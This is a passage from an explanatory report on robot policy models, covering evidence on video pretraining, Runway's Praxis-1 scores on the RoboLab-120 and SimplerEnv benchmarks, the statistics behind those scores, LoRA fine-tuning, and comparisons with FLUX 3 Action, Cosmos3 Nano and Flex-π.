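These symbols are called latent actions. In ViPRA's main pretraining, a model that already handles video and language learns to predict a future frame together with the latent actions that lead to it. A further component then learns from 100 to 200 teleoperated demonstrations to produce continuous commands for a particular robot. ViPRA reports gains of 16% on the simulated benchmark SIMPLER and 13% on real tasks over the strongest earlier methods that produce continuous commands.

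ViPRA shows that video without recorded actions can be useful, but it doesn't settle whether that video needs to show robots. Its pretraining set contained 198,000 clips of people handling objects and a total of 198,000 clips of robots from three sources. The SIMPLER tests used a WidowX arm on tasks from the Bridge robot dataset. A version of that dataset supplied 25,400 of the pretraining clips, so part of the pretraining video closely resembled the tests.

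The real-robot result is more informative about transfer between bodies. Routray and colleagues tested ViPRA on Franka Panda arms, while the robot clips came from collections recorded with other arms. The tasks included covering an object with a cloth and stacking cups, with 180 demonstrations for each type of task. The methods ViPRA beat used different base models and training, so the choice of video may not explain the whole gain.

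### What robot recordings add

In the Stanford experiment, a policy that started from a general video generator still failed almost a third of the time. When the team first trained the generator further on its "robot-video" collection, success rose to 97.8%, and to 96.6% in the version that generates video and actions together. In both versions, the extra training removed more than 90% of the remaining failures. It used no action labels, so the benefit must have come from the images, not from recorded commands.

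This step also made the model causal, so the gain can't be attributed to the new data alone. The collection was broader than its name suggests. *OpenWAM* lists about 14,600 hours of source video, of which 51% (7,434 hours) shows simulated robots and about 44% shows real ones. Most of the rest shows people guiding handheld grippers, and only 221 hours show ordinary human activity.

LIBERO-Long is a simulated test, so simulated robot video may have been especially useful preparation for it. The comparison also lacks a model given the same causal adaptation with another 10,000 hours of web video, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required robot video and how much came from further training and the change in design.

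Wang and colleagues compared data mixtures more directly in the other *OpenWAM*. Every model trained in this stage got 600 hours of data. One used only robot data. Two others used 350 hours of first-person human video and 250 hours of robot data, with one learning from the human video first and the other learning from both at once. A further model skipped this stage for comparison.

All four models then received the same fine-tuning on clean scenes in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with more than 50 tasks for two-armed robots. The team tested them in clean scenes and in scenes with heavy random changes that the fine-tuning data didn't contain. The extra pretraining stage improved results modestly in the clean scenes and much more in the changed scenes. Robot data alone gave the best results in the clean scenes. In the changed scenes, both mixtures did better than robot data alone, with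 less than half as much robot data. The order of training made little difference.

So human video can add something that more robot data of the same kind doesn't. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because human video covers a wider range of scenes and interactions, while robot data ties the model to movements a robot can carry out. But none of the models learned from human video alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could replace robot data entirely. Another lab could test this by training a model on human video alone and comparing it with the team's released models, such as OpenWAM's *pretrain_robot_only*.

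Wang and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion to Runway's from their largest model, OpenWAM-α, which they trained on about 6,400 hours of human, robot and simulated data. It did well on most benchmarks but poorly on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting and image noise. Its success rate there averaged 69.2%, but was only 33.8% when the camera moved. The researchers partly blame a lack of varied single-arm data, since their only real single-arm recordings came from one platform with fixed cameras. They call large, diverse robot manipulation data the "decisive ingredient" of such a model.

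That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the models in this comparison differ in design as well as data. One of them, ImageWAM, reached 83.1% on LIBERO-Plus without pretraining on robot or human manipulation data. The researchers attribute this to the model predicting a single future frame instead of a long clip, which gives errors less chance to build up. A better design can apparently make up for a lot of missing robot data.

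### Why the studies give different answers

The studies use words such as "robot video" and "pretraining" for rather different things:

| Study | Starting point | Data in the comparison | Recorded robot actions in this stage? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | "From scratch" | Web video or teleoperated robot video | Apparently not | Placement error |
| Routray and colleagues | Video-language model | Human and robot video together | No, but the model infers latent actions | Task success |
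| Wang's *OpenWAM* | Video generator | Robot data alone or mixed with human video | Yes, in the robot data | Task success |
| Stanford's *OpenWAM* | Video generator | No further video, or mostly real and simulated robot video | No | Task success |

For a robot company, the most important difference may be that teleoperated recordings include the robot's commands as well as video. Runway's chart appears to compare only the video, but a company with 1,000 hours of these recordings would hardly discard the commands. Even if web video and robot video were equally good as video, the complete robot recordings could still be more useful. This may help explain why Wang's robot-only model did best in familiar scenes, since it could be trained to predict actions on all 600 hours.

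Results also depend on how closely the pretraining data resembles the test. Stanford added a lot of simulated robot video and saw a large gain in a simulated test. In Wang's experiment, pretraining mattered mainly in the changed scenes, where the mixtures with human video scored highest. Robot data alone ranked first only in scenes like those used for fine-tuning. Runway's teleoperated video may have shown different robots or camera angles from those in its placement test. If so, it would have lost much of its advantage over web video, and similar scores would be less surprising.

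The human videos also differ. The clips in Wang's comparison come from EgoDex, which was filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task. They show hands and objects close up, much as a robot's head camera would. Web video filmed from an onlooker's viewpoint covers many more places and activities, but the hands may be small or hidden, and much of the footage shows no manipulation. Evidence that first-person video helps therefore supports Runway's claim about third-person video only indirectly.

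The robot's body may matter too. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes a policy for the company's humanoid robot, NEO, that derives its actions from generated video. According to the company, training on internet video lets NEO handle new objects, movements and tasks without large-scale robot pretraining, partly because its hardware is designed so that human movements transfer well to it. 1X is describing its own product, but the explanation is plausible, because a video of a person opening a jar is a better guide for a machine with two arms and fingers than for a single arm with a two-part gripper. Web video could therefore be a better substitute for robot video on Noble Machines' humanoid than on Standard Bots' industrial arm.

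Another experiment from the Stanford team suggests which robot data might still be necessary. The researchers trained a separate component to turn predicted video into actions, then reused it without further training on four new simulated tasks. When the component learned only from successful demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 44.5% of attempts. Adding 32,000 short recordings (only about 57 hours) of the robot trying other movements, including many that failed, raised success to 94.0%.

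The component also had to work without the task instruction or earlier history. When it received both, the additional recordings raised success only from 44.5% to 47.0%. The Stanford team suggests that instructions and history may let a model memorise what to do in its training tasks, so it learns less about how movements produce the changes in the video.

The video predictor in this experiment came from a model trained on demonstrations of the new tasks, including their actions, so the experiment didn't test whether a robot can learn new tasks from video alone. It also took place entirely in simulation, where a computer can easily restore the same scene and try another movement. But if the result holds on real robots, a developer might use general video to teach a model about objects and tasks, and a modest amount of varied robot data to teach it what its own movements do. Runway would then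 be right that most of the data can come from ordinary video, but the most useful robot data would include the failed attempts that teleoperators usually try to avoid.

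## How well does Praxis-1 do on the RoboLab-120 benchmark?

Praxis-1 has a 46.2% success rate on RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. The robot follows written instructions, and most tasks involve picking things up and putting them somewhere else. The score is Runway's main evidence that Praxis-1 can finish jobs rather than just place objects closer to a target. Praxis-1 ranked fifth on the public leaderboard in November and was still fifth on 5 December 2026.

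### What the benchmark tests

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix a weakness of older simulated tests. In LIBERO, for example, developers often fine-tune a policy in nearly the same simulated environments they test it in, so a high score may only show that the policy has memorised the setup. The policies in the RoboLab paper learned from recordings of a real robot and were run in the simulator only for the test.

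The simulator is NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which computes how objects fall and collide and renders what the robot's cameras would see. The simulated robot copies the one used to collect the DROID dataset, with a seven-joint Franka Panda arm, a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and another beside the table. The policy sends target positions for the seven joints and a command to open or close the gripper. The office-like background also imitates DROID, but the objects are less familiar, since only 68 of the benchmark's 99 object words appear in DROID's vocabulary.

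An average scene contains nine objects, and an average task has two subtasks. Yang and colleagues rate difficulty by adding the number of subtasks to a weight for the hardest skill involved:

difficulty = number of subtasks + skill weight

The weight is 0 for recognising an object, 1 for spatial reasoning, 2 for procedural skills such as stacking, and 3 for turning objects over or handling moving ones. Turning one mug the right way up would score 1 + 3 = 4. Tasks that score up to 2 count as simple (64 tasks), those that score 3 or 4 as moderate (39), and the rest as complex (17).

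The tasks also have labels for the abilities they need, and some have more than one. The 84 visual tasks depend on an object's colour, size or type. The 42 relational tasks involve counting, position or words such as "and" and "or". There are also 22 procedural tasks.

The benchmark's rules on training data are looser than the paper's own experiment, in which all five policies were fine-tuned on DROID. Yang and colleagues say they designed the benchmark for policies trained on real-world data, without additional training in simulation. The leaderboard has no column for training data, so readers can compare the entries' sizes and sensors but can't check whether they all learned from similar recordings.

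### One task from start to finish

One of the tasks is "Put all plastic bottles away in the bin." The simulator sets out a table with the bottles, the bin and some other objects. The policy then works in its usual loop, except that the simulator moves the arm and renders the new images. For each object that has to move, the program tracks whether the gripper grasps it, holds it over the target and drops it, and whether the object ends up in the right place. The episode succeeds if the program finds that the final positions meet the task's conditions.

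In one recorded attempt, π0.5 put all the bottles in the bin but also put in an orange. The attempt counted as a success, though it would be a mistake in a recycling plant. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* uses it to show the limits of a success rate. RoboLab logs wrong grasps, dropped objects and collisions separately, but they don't lower the success rate.

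The benchmark has a second score that gives partial credit for completed steps. On complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 13.5% of episodes but earned 44% of the available credit, so it often got well into a task before failing. The leaderboard gives no partial-credit score for Praxis-1, so it is unclear how close its failed attempts came to success.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect a policy's performance. In another example from the project page, a policy took 8.9 seconds to obey "Take all the bananas out of the bin" and 20.1 seconds to obey "Take the bananas out". It never finished when told to "Empty the grey bin". Across all 120 tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% with the default instructions to 15.3% with vague ones. The leaderboard uses the 28.0% figure as π0.5's overall score, so its scores appear to measure performance on fairly clear requests.

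### Which systems rank above Praxis-1

Runway's release announcement compares Praxis-1 with three other models, all of which score lower. NVIDIA's leaderboard also lists four systems that score higher:

| Rank | System | NVIDIA's label | Successful episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Agentic LM | 2,579 of 3,000 | 86.0% |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agentic LM | 685 of 1,200 | 57.1% |
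| 3 | Lakeside | LWM | 1,531 of 3,000 | 51.0% |
| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 590 of 1,200 | 49.2% |
| 5 | **Praxis-1** | WAM | 555 of 1,200 | 46.2% |
| 6 (tied) | FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 515 of 1,200 | 42.9% |
| 8 | Cosmos3 Nano | WAM | 441 of 1,200 | 36.8% |
| 11 (tied) | π0.5 | VLA | 336 of 1,200 | 28.0% |

In its announcement, Runway calls Praxis-1 the top world action model on the leaderboard and says it outperforms every open-weight VLA, but doesn't claim first place overall. Le Fil Robotique also ranks it first only among world action models and open-source end-to-end policies, which are single trained systems that turn camera images into robot commands.

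Both of Runway's claims depend on how one classifies the systems that score above Praxis-1. BiMind v0.5 is a VLA that scores higher, so the second claim holds only if its weights are closed. This is plausible, because Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) lists the previous version, BiMind v0.1, as closed source. Lakeside is harder to classify. NVIDIA labels it "LWM" without spelling out the abbreviation, but "WM" probably stands for "world model". If Lakeside adapts a pretrained world model to output actions, it is effectively a world action model, and it outscores Praxis-1 with 5 billion parameters, compared with Praxis-1's 27.3 billion.

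The top two entries are "agentic" language models, which generally work differently from a policy like Praxis-1. An agentic system can break an instruction into steps, call separate tools for vision and movement, look at the result and try again. One documented example is Noematrix's *RoboRSI*, whose name is similar to that of the second-placed entry, though the two may be unrelated. In RoboRSI, language models act as a manager that splits up the job, a planner that writes a plan, an engineer that runs the robot's skills, and a reviewer that looks for the cause of any failure. When a sequence works reliably, the system saves it as ordinary code.

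How well a language model controls a robot depends partly on its tools. According to Anthropic, language models completed at most 5.5% of tasks when they controlled a robot arm with low-level methods, and did better when they could direct pretrained policies. A system of this kind could therefore use Praxis-1 to control the robot's movements. AMP1's high score suggests that planning and checking can add a great deal, but it doesn't show that models like Praxis-1 are obsolete. AMP1 may also benefit from its sensors, since NVIDIA's listing indicates that it uses depth measurements, while Praxis-1 uses only ordinary colour images and the robot's state.

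AMP1's lead continues a rapid rise in the benchmark's top score. The best policy in the April paper, π0.5, scored 28.0%, and by late September FLUX 3 Action led with 42.9%. NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process.

### Where Praxis-1 gains its points

Praxis-1 does almost as well on complex tasks as on simple ones. It succeeded in 46.9% of episodes on simple tasks, 47.9% on moderate ones and 40.0% on complex ones. FLUX 3 Action did slightly better on simple tasks, at 49.1%, but it trails Praxis-1 overall because it fell to 39.2% on moderate tasks and 28.2% on complex ones. BiMind v0.5 ranks above Praxis-1 overall but succeeded in only 32.4% of episodes on complex tasks.

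This fits the idea that a model trained to predict how a scene unfolds can keep track of a task with several steps. However, FLUX 3 Action also predicts video, so video prediction alone can't explain the difference between the two models. Only 17 of the tasks are complex, so success on a few could account for most of the gap.

By ability label, Praxis-1 beat NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano on visual tasks (38.3% to 26.1%) and procedural tasks (40.0% to 27.3%), but they tied on relational tasks, where each succeeded in 207 of 420 episodes. Praxis-1's advantage is therefore in picking out the right object and handling it, not in understanding "left of" or "two of the three". Visual tasks are still its weakest category, perhaps partly because almost a third of the object words are missing from DROID.

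The leaderboard also lists about 70 GB of memory for Praxis-1. This is somewhat more than the model's weights need at 16-bit precision, so it probably ran at 16-bit. A version compressed to fit on a GPU with less memory may not match the 46.2%.

The result also gives little evidence about whether Praxis-1 computes its plans quickly enough for a real robot. The code page for NVIDIA's *RoboLab* counts the policy's computing time as part of each simulation step, which suggests that the simulation pauses while the policy computes. Real objects, such as a rolling ball, would keep moving during that time.

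### How much of the lead could be luck?

A second run of the same model would give a slightly different score, because both the policy and the simulator involve some randomness. If the 1,200 episodes were independent, the standard error of Praxis-1's success rate would be:

√(0.4625 × 0.5375 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 1.44 percentage points

Praxis-1's 95% confidence interval then runs from about 43.4% to 49.1%. FLUX 3 Action's standard error is nearly the same, so the standard error of the difference between the two models is about 2.0 points. Praxis-1's lead of 3.3 points is 1.6 times that. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

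By the same calculation, BiMind v0.5's lead over Praxis-1 is only 1.4 standard errors, so the two could easily have swapped fourth and fifth place. Praxis-1 leads Cosmos3 Nano by 4.7 standard errors and π0.5 by more than nine, and gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The episodes are not fully independent, though, because Praxis-1 attempted each task ten times. A policy that can't distinguish limes from lemons will probably fail most of its ten attempts at a task that requires it to. The correlation ρ measures how similar the outcomes of attempts at the same task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than the outcomes of attempts at different tasks, and 1 if the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others.

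The repetition has opposite effects on the uncertainty of two estimates. The first is Praxis-1's score if someone reran the same 120 tasks. The simple formula overstates this uncertainty, because tasks that the model always passes or always fails add no randomness to the score. If ρ were 0.5, for example, the standard error would fall to 1.44 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 1.0 point.

A robot maker is more likely to want to know how the model would do on new tasks of a similar kind. Ten attempts at one task are much less informative about this than one attempt at each of ten tasks. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1)ρ, which is 5.5 for the same ρ. The standard error becomes 3.4 points and the 95% interval widens to about 40–53%. In the extreme case of ρ = 1, there are effectively only 120 observations, and the interval is about 37–55%. Narrowing it would require more tasks, since more attempts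 at the same ones would hardly help.

Black Forest Labs reports an average success rate of 42.2% for its best version of FLUX 3 Action, with a standard error of 0.36 points. It would take about 19,000 independent episodes to get an error that small, so the company probably ran the benchmark many times. If the leaderboard entry is the same version, its score of 42.9% was slightly lucky. Praxis-1 leads the 42.2% average by 4.0 points, or about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably the better of the two on these 120 tasks. Judging whether it would also do better on new tasks would require comparing the two models' results task by task, since both faced the same easy and hard ones.

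Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 attempts per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than 10 points. That is cautious for overall scores, which they say are much more precise than scores on a single task, but it is good advice for individual tasks. With ten attempts and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on one task is about 30 points either way.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

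Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab with RoboArena, which tests policies on real robots and gives each one an Elo score, a rating originally developed for chess players. Four policies had results on both benchmarks, and they ranked in the same order on each. According to the leaderboard page, policies rank in RoboLab "as they do in the real world".

This is weak evidence because it covers only four policies. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly about 4% of the time. The correlation between the scores themselves was 0.68, but with four data points the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99, which excludes almost nothing. All four policies were VLAs, with RoboLab scores from 3.4% to 28.0%, so the comparison didn't include a world action model or any policy that scores as high as Praxis-1. It also can't show whether a gap of three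 or four points in the simulator would hold on a real robot.

The tasks also limit what the benchmark can predict. RoboLab uses rigid objects on a table, and its creators say it doesn't fully capture cloth, cables or bags, or skills that require precise control of force. A good score is therefore weak evidence that Praxis-1 can pack a gift bag, one of the jobs Runway trained it to do.

Runway also tried replacing the physics simulator with a video model. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026), the study of eight VLAs mentioned earlier, found a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real scores. The real results came from RoboArena. For the simulated ones, the researchers gave the first images of each recorded test to GWM Robotics, which then generated up to 30 seconds of video in response to the policy's actions.

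Each policy had about 180 simulated runs on average, but the study doesn't give the number of distinct tasks. About ten people rated each run. Their ratings correctly identified the best and worst policies, with some small errors in the order of the six in between.

This is better evidence than RoboLab's own check, because it covers twice as many policies and finds a stronger relationship. Still, with eight policies, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.74 to 0.99. One very good policy and one very bad one can also produce a high correlation even if the simulation separates the middling ones poorly.

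In September, Runway summarised the study by saying that its simulations predict real-world results "with 0.95 correlation". A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, not whether the scores match, so a policy that succeeds 60% of the time in simulation may not do so on a real robot. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real attempts, and in 50%, 60% and 70% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1.0, yet the worst policy's simulated success rate is two and a half times its real one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and say that they tested the ranking of policies, not the prediction of absolute success rates.

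Video models could inflate scores because they learn what usually happens, and in most videos a hand that reaches for a cup picks it up. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* warns that a world model can "self-correct" a failure, for example by showing a successful grasp when the robot's actions would have missed. If this helps every policy about equally, the success rates come out too high but the ranking stays the same. *GigaWorld-1* compared seven video world models with real robot runs and found that good evaluation depends more on following the robot's actions faithfully over long periods than on realistic images.

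Runway would need particular care to evaluate Praxis-1 this way, because the policy and the world model share the same kind of video pretraining. If both wrongly predict that a heavy jug will lift easily, the simulation will show the mistaken plan succeeding. RoboLab's physics engine avoids this problem because it computes movement from masses and friction rather than learned predictions.

RoboLab's success rates don't carry over directly to real robots, and could be too low or too high. Simulated images still look somewhat different from real ones, which may make a policy trained on real images do worse in simulation than it would at a real table. But the test's cameras closely match the real DROID setup, and a customer's cameras may not. On two easy tasks, including putting a banana in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded 90–100% of the time under different lighting but only 60% when the researchers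 moved the wrist camera.

The mix of tasks matters at least as much. π0.5 handles these easy tasks well but succeeds in only 28.0% of episodes across the full benchmark. Praxis-1's 46.2% is also an average over a particular set of tasks. Its success rate might be much higher in a warehouse where it puts similar boxes into one bin, and much lower in one where it packs soft bags.

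## How well does Praxis-1 adapt to new robots?

Praxis-1 succeeded in 80.0% of attempts in SimplerEnv, a simulated test, after fine-tuning on a robot absent from its training data. Runway also reports that a humanoid running the model learned from half an hour of examples to put wooden planks into a container. Both results suggest that the model can adapt to new robots, though neither shows how much video pretraining helped.

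### What changes with the robot

Robots can differ in their cameras, the form of their commands and their control frequency, which is the number of commands they accept per second. Runway set the control frequency and the format of the robot's state separately for each customer of its earlier policy, which was built on GWM-1. Developers who download Praxis-1 have to make these choices themselves.

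The robot in the SimplerEnv test is a one-armed machine on wheels. Google used it for RT-1, a policy it published in December 2022, and Runway calls the machine "Google's RT-1 robot". It differs in several ways from the Franka arm in RoboLab-120:

| | Franka arm | Google's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | One on the wrist, one beside the table | One on the head |
| Each command | Target positions for seven joints, plus the gripper | A movement and rotation of the hand, plus the gripper |
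| Commands per second | 15 | 3 |
| Commands in 1.6 seconds | 24 | About 5 |

The command rate affects the size of each movement. Suppose a model has learned to move the hand 1 cm per command on a robot that takes 15 commands per second, so the hand travels at 15 cm per second. On a robot that takes 3 commands per second, the same output moves the hand at only 3 cm per second, and the model has to learn to take steps five times as large to match the original speed.

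Software can handle part of the change in cameras. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes padding the input to another robot policy, VLA-JEPA, when a robot has too few camera views and trimming it when there are too many. Padding keeps the input the right size but can't replace the missing information. Without a wrist camera, a policy trained on close-up views of the fingers has to learn to judge a grasp from the head camera alone.

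Ideally, fine-tuning keeps what the model knows about objects and instructions, and changes only how it connects that knowledge to the robot.

### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

LoRA's small added matrices act as a correction to some of the network's own matrices, the large tables of weights that turn one layer's output into the next layer's input. For a matrix W, the adapted version is:

W′ = W + BA

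Suppose W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 5,000 columns, while B has 5,000 rows and 16 columns. Their product BA is the same size as W, but the developer trains only the two thin matrices:

(16 × 5,000) + (5,000 × 16) = 160,000 weights

That is 0.64% of the original 25 million. B usually starts at zero, so training begins with the model's behavior unchanged. After training, the developer can add BA to W once, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

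The saving limits what the correction can do. Matrix A condenses the layer's 5,000 inputs into 16 numbers, and matrix B spreads them over 5,000 outputs, so the correction can respond to only 16 combinations of the inputs. This may be enough to adjust for a longer arm or a different camera angle, but too little for a robot that moves in a very different way. The limit also makes it harder for the network to memorise a small dataset.

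If LoRA trained 0.64% of all Praxis-1's weights, that would be about 173 million weights. Training them at 16 bytes each would take 2.8 GB of memory on top of the 54 GB for the fixed weights, compared with about 432 GB for full fine-tuning. Both methods also need memory for intermediate results. The finished correction would take about 0.35 GB to store, so a company with three kinds of robot could keep one copy of Praxis-1 and three correction files instead of three 54 GB models.

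The percentage depends on the rank and on which matrices the developer adapts. NVIDIA's *Video2World LoRA Post-training with Cosmos Nemo Assets* gives about 1–2% for a video world model with 2 billion parameters. For language models, NVIDIA recommends LoRA to developers with limited memory, and full fine-tuning to those who need maximum accuracy and have the resources to update all the weights.

Developers can also combine LoRA and full fine-tuning in one policy. For MolmoAct2, which has a separate action expert, Hugging Face suggests LoRA as a practical choice for the vision-language part when a developer has fewer than 200 real-world demonstrations. The action expert stays fully trainable, which Hugging Face describes as "crucial for model performance". For larger datasets, it usually recommends full fine-tuning. The same approach would make sense for Praxis-1 if it has a separate action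 expert, because commands change more from robot to robot than the appearance of a cup does.

Runway's release announcement doesn't specify which method produced the SimplerEnv result, so the 80.0% is not evidence that LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning.

### The SimplerEnv test

Runway compares Praxis-1's 80.0% with 52.4% for the original RT-1 policy. SimplerEnv is the software for SIMPLER, the benchmark on which Routray and colleagues tested ViPRA with a different arm. SIMPLER's creators copied real test setups in a simulator so that policies trained on real recordings could be tested without a physical robot.

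The four usual tests for Google's robot are picking up a Coke can, moving one object near another, opening or closing a drawer, and opening a drawer and putting an apple in it. Researchers can run them in two settings. In "visual matching", the simulator closely imitates the real scene and uses a photograph of it as the background. In "variant aggregation", the simulator changes things like the lighting, background and table surface.

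Runway probably tested Praxis-1 on the same four tasks as RT-1 under visual matching, though its announcement doesn't name the tasks or the setting. In RT-1's published results under visual matching, it scores 85.7% on the can task, 44.2% on moving objects, 73.0% on drawers and 6.5% on the apple task. These average 52.4%, the same figure Runway gives for RT-1. Under variant aggregation, RT-1's average is 43.7%.

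RT-1's average is low mainly because it almost always fails with the apple. It averages 67.6% on the other three tasks. Even if it had never failed with the apple, its overall average would be only 75.7%, so Praxis-1 must have done better than RT-1 on at least one of the other tasks.

RT-1 is also an old and very small model, with about 35 million parameters, so more recent policies provide a better comparison. On the same four tasks under visual matching, CogACT, a VLA from 2024, scores 74.8%. Praxis-1's 80.0% is a good score, but X-VLA had already reached 80.4% a year earlier, in 2025, with 0.9 billion parameters, a thirtieth as many as Praxis-1.

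Praxis-1 was first trained on data from this robot during fine-tuning, which is the more interesting part of Runway's result. How impressive this is depends on how much data Runway used. Google's public collection for the robot contains about 87,000 demonstrations. If Runway used all of them, the test shows that Praxis-1 can learn to control a new robot from a lot of data, which many networks can do. If it used 100, the result would be remarkable. The best evidence would be Praxis-1's scores after training on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, compared with those of a VLA trained on the same data.

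### Planks, and other work on real robots

Noble Machines provides the most detailed partner result. Its legged humanoid learned to pick up wooden planks one at a time and place them in a container. Le Fil Robotique, summarizing an article in The Robot Report, says the robot succeeded in 15 of 15 attempts after training on half an hour of examples. The robot then faced a disordered pile of planks it hadn't seen before and cleared it in 6 of 10 attempts.

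The figures appear to come from Runway, not from Noble. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) attributes the trial results to Runway, citing The Robot Report.

Half an hour is very little robot data, amounting to 90 demonstrations if each took 20 seconds. But even after 15 successes in a row, the 95% interval for the robot's success rate is about 80–100%, so it might still fail one time in five. For the disordered pile, the interval is about 31–83%.

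The drop between the two tests is probably real. If both were equally hard, there would be less than a 2% chance of all four failures falling in the second test. But the new planks may not be the only reason for the drop. If an attempt meant clearing a whole pile, the robot had to handle several planks correctly in a row. With five planks in the pile, a robot that handled each one correctly 90% of the time would clear it in only 59% of attempts. Praxis-1 might therefore have handled unfamiliar planks quite well and still scored 6 out of 10.

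Noble's own technology may have made the job easier. The Robot Report lists AI-driven whole-body control as a feature of the company's Moby humanoid. If that system kept the robot stable, Praxis-1 might only have had to direct the arms and hands. Planks are also stiff and similar in shape, so a good VLA might have learned the job from the same half hour of examples. Training both models on those examples and comparing the results would show whether video pretraining made the difference.

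There is less evidence for Standard Bots' industrial arm and Ultra's warehouse robot. Runway's announcements include videos of both but no success rates. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway publie Praxis-1, un modèle d'action du monde à poids ouverts* (2026) reports that the partners have released no figures from pilot projects.

Runway says that one version of Praxis-1 has adapted to a variety of robots. This most likely means that each partner fine-tuned its own copy of the same weights. That is useful because a robot maker doesn't have to train a model from scratch. Controlling all three robots with one unchanged set of weights would be a greater achievement.

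In a larger real-world test on a Franka FR3 arm, Praxis-1 completed 88 of 100 attempts at simple tasks, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Action completed 80, according to Spider's Web. The FR3 is the successor to the Franka Panda that RoboLab-120 simulates, so this result is weak evidence that Praxis-1 can adapt to a new robot. It does show that Praxis-1 works on real hardware and that its success rate on easy tasks can be far higher than its 46.2% on the benchmark.

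The lead over FLUX 3 Action is less certain. If the attempts were independent, two equally good policies would differ by at least eight successes about one time in eight. A team would need roughly 325 attempts per policy to have a good chance of confirming a true gap of 88% to 80%.

### What the videos show

Most of Runway's public material on real robots consists of short clips. In September, Runway showed four situations that it said "defeat policies trained on demonstrations alone":

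- many nearly identical objects, of which the robot has to pick one
- cluttered tableware, with some pieces hiding others
- ice and clear plastic, which give weak cues about depth
- cloth, which has no fixed point to grasp

These are sensible choices for a model that learned from video. A clear plastic cup is visible mostly by its edges and reflections. Ordinary films contain many such cups, but a policy trained only on demonstrations with solid blocks would never have seen one.

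But a clip proves only that the robot succeeded at least once. If a policy succeeds one time in five, its developers need five takes on average to get a good video. The September announcement gave no success rates for these cases.

The case of nearly identical objects shows why success rates matter. By November, Runway had acknowledged that Praxis-1 has trouble with objects that look alike, ambiguous instructions and long sequences of actions, according to Le Fil Robotique. The September clip may be genuine, but it was a poor guide to how reliably the model handles lookalike objects.

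Another pair of clips shows the same policy working in a studio and then in a kitchen "without retraining". The studio has controlled light and a fixed rig, while the kitchen has mixed light and a domestic counter. This tests adaptation to a new place rather than to a new robot. A warehouse operator might care more about adaptation to new places, since it may buy 50 identical robots and put each in a different place. Runway could measure this by running the same task 100 times in each room and reporting both success rates.

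One September video shows a robot on a mobile base approaching a shelf, taking a book and putting it away. This combines driving with arm movement, and stopping 10 cm too far away can put the book out of reach. The November release adds clips with more specific instructions, such as placing a white mug upside down on a yellow tray. The robot has to find the right objects and turn the mug over, so the clip demonstrates more than simple pick-and-place, but it doesn't show how often the robot drops the mug.

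### Tests by outside users

Anyone with suitable hardware has been able to test Praxis-1 since 11 November. On 22 November, Le Fil Robotique still listed independent evaluations on physical robots as a development to watch for.

A test of three earlier models by Positronic Robotics shows how outsiders could evaluate a robot policy. The test used a real arm and was blind, which normally means that the judges don't know which policy is in control. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano in 27 and π0.5 in 13. Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action, un modèle d'action* (2026) presents this as confirming FLUX 3 Action's lead on RoboLab-120. The test does confirm a large lead over π0.5, but a difference of one success is too small to show that FLUX 3 Action is better than Cosmos 3 Nano.

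FLUX 3 Action's 93% in that test isn't comparable to Praxis-1's 88% on the Franka FR3. FLUX 3 Action scored 80% in the FR3 test, so the tasks or conditions there were probably harder. To compare the models, outside users will need to run them on the same robot, with the same objects in the same starting positions. To test Runway's claim about adaptation, they will also need a robot that none of the models was trained on, and to fine-tune each model on the same small set of demonstrations.

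## How does Praxis-1 compare with other world action models?

Praxis-1 scores higher on RoboLab-120 than its best-known open-weight rivals but is also far larger. FLUX 3 Action, from the company behind the FLUX image generators, has about a quarter as many parameters and scores 3.3 percentage points lower. NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano policy is between them in size and scores lower than either. Flex-π, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, is the smallest of the four and can skip some of its predictions to save time.

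| | Praxis-1 | FLUX 3 Action | Cosmos3 Nano policy | Flex-π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 billion | 7 billion | 16 billion | 6 billion |
| Starting point | Video pretraining shared with Runway's world models | FLUX 3 (video, images and sound) | Cosmos 3 Nano (text, images, video, sound and actions) | Wan 2.2 5B (video) |
| Predicts besides actions | Video | Video | Video | Video, 3D geometry and object features, all optional |
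| Robot data | Manipulation tasks, from lifting cans to packing gift bags | Joint video and action training, then data from the target robot | 8 million action samples, including driving and first-person motion, then DROID | About 500 hours from two-armed robots, then data for the target task |
| Computing time | No figure in the release announcement | 0.05 s per second of motion | 0.15 s per second of motion | 0.06 s per plan for actions only, 0.19 s for everything |
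| Weights and licence | Open, Apache 2.0 | Open, non-commercial | Open, commercial use allowed | Downloadable |

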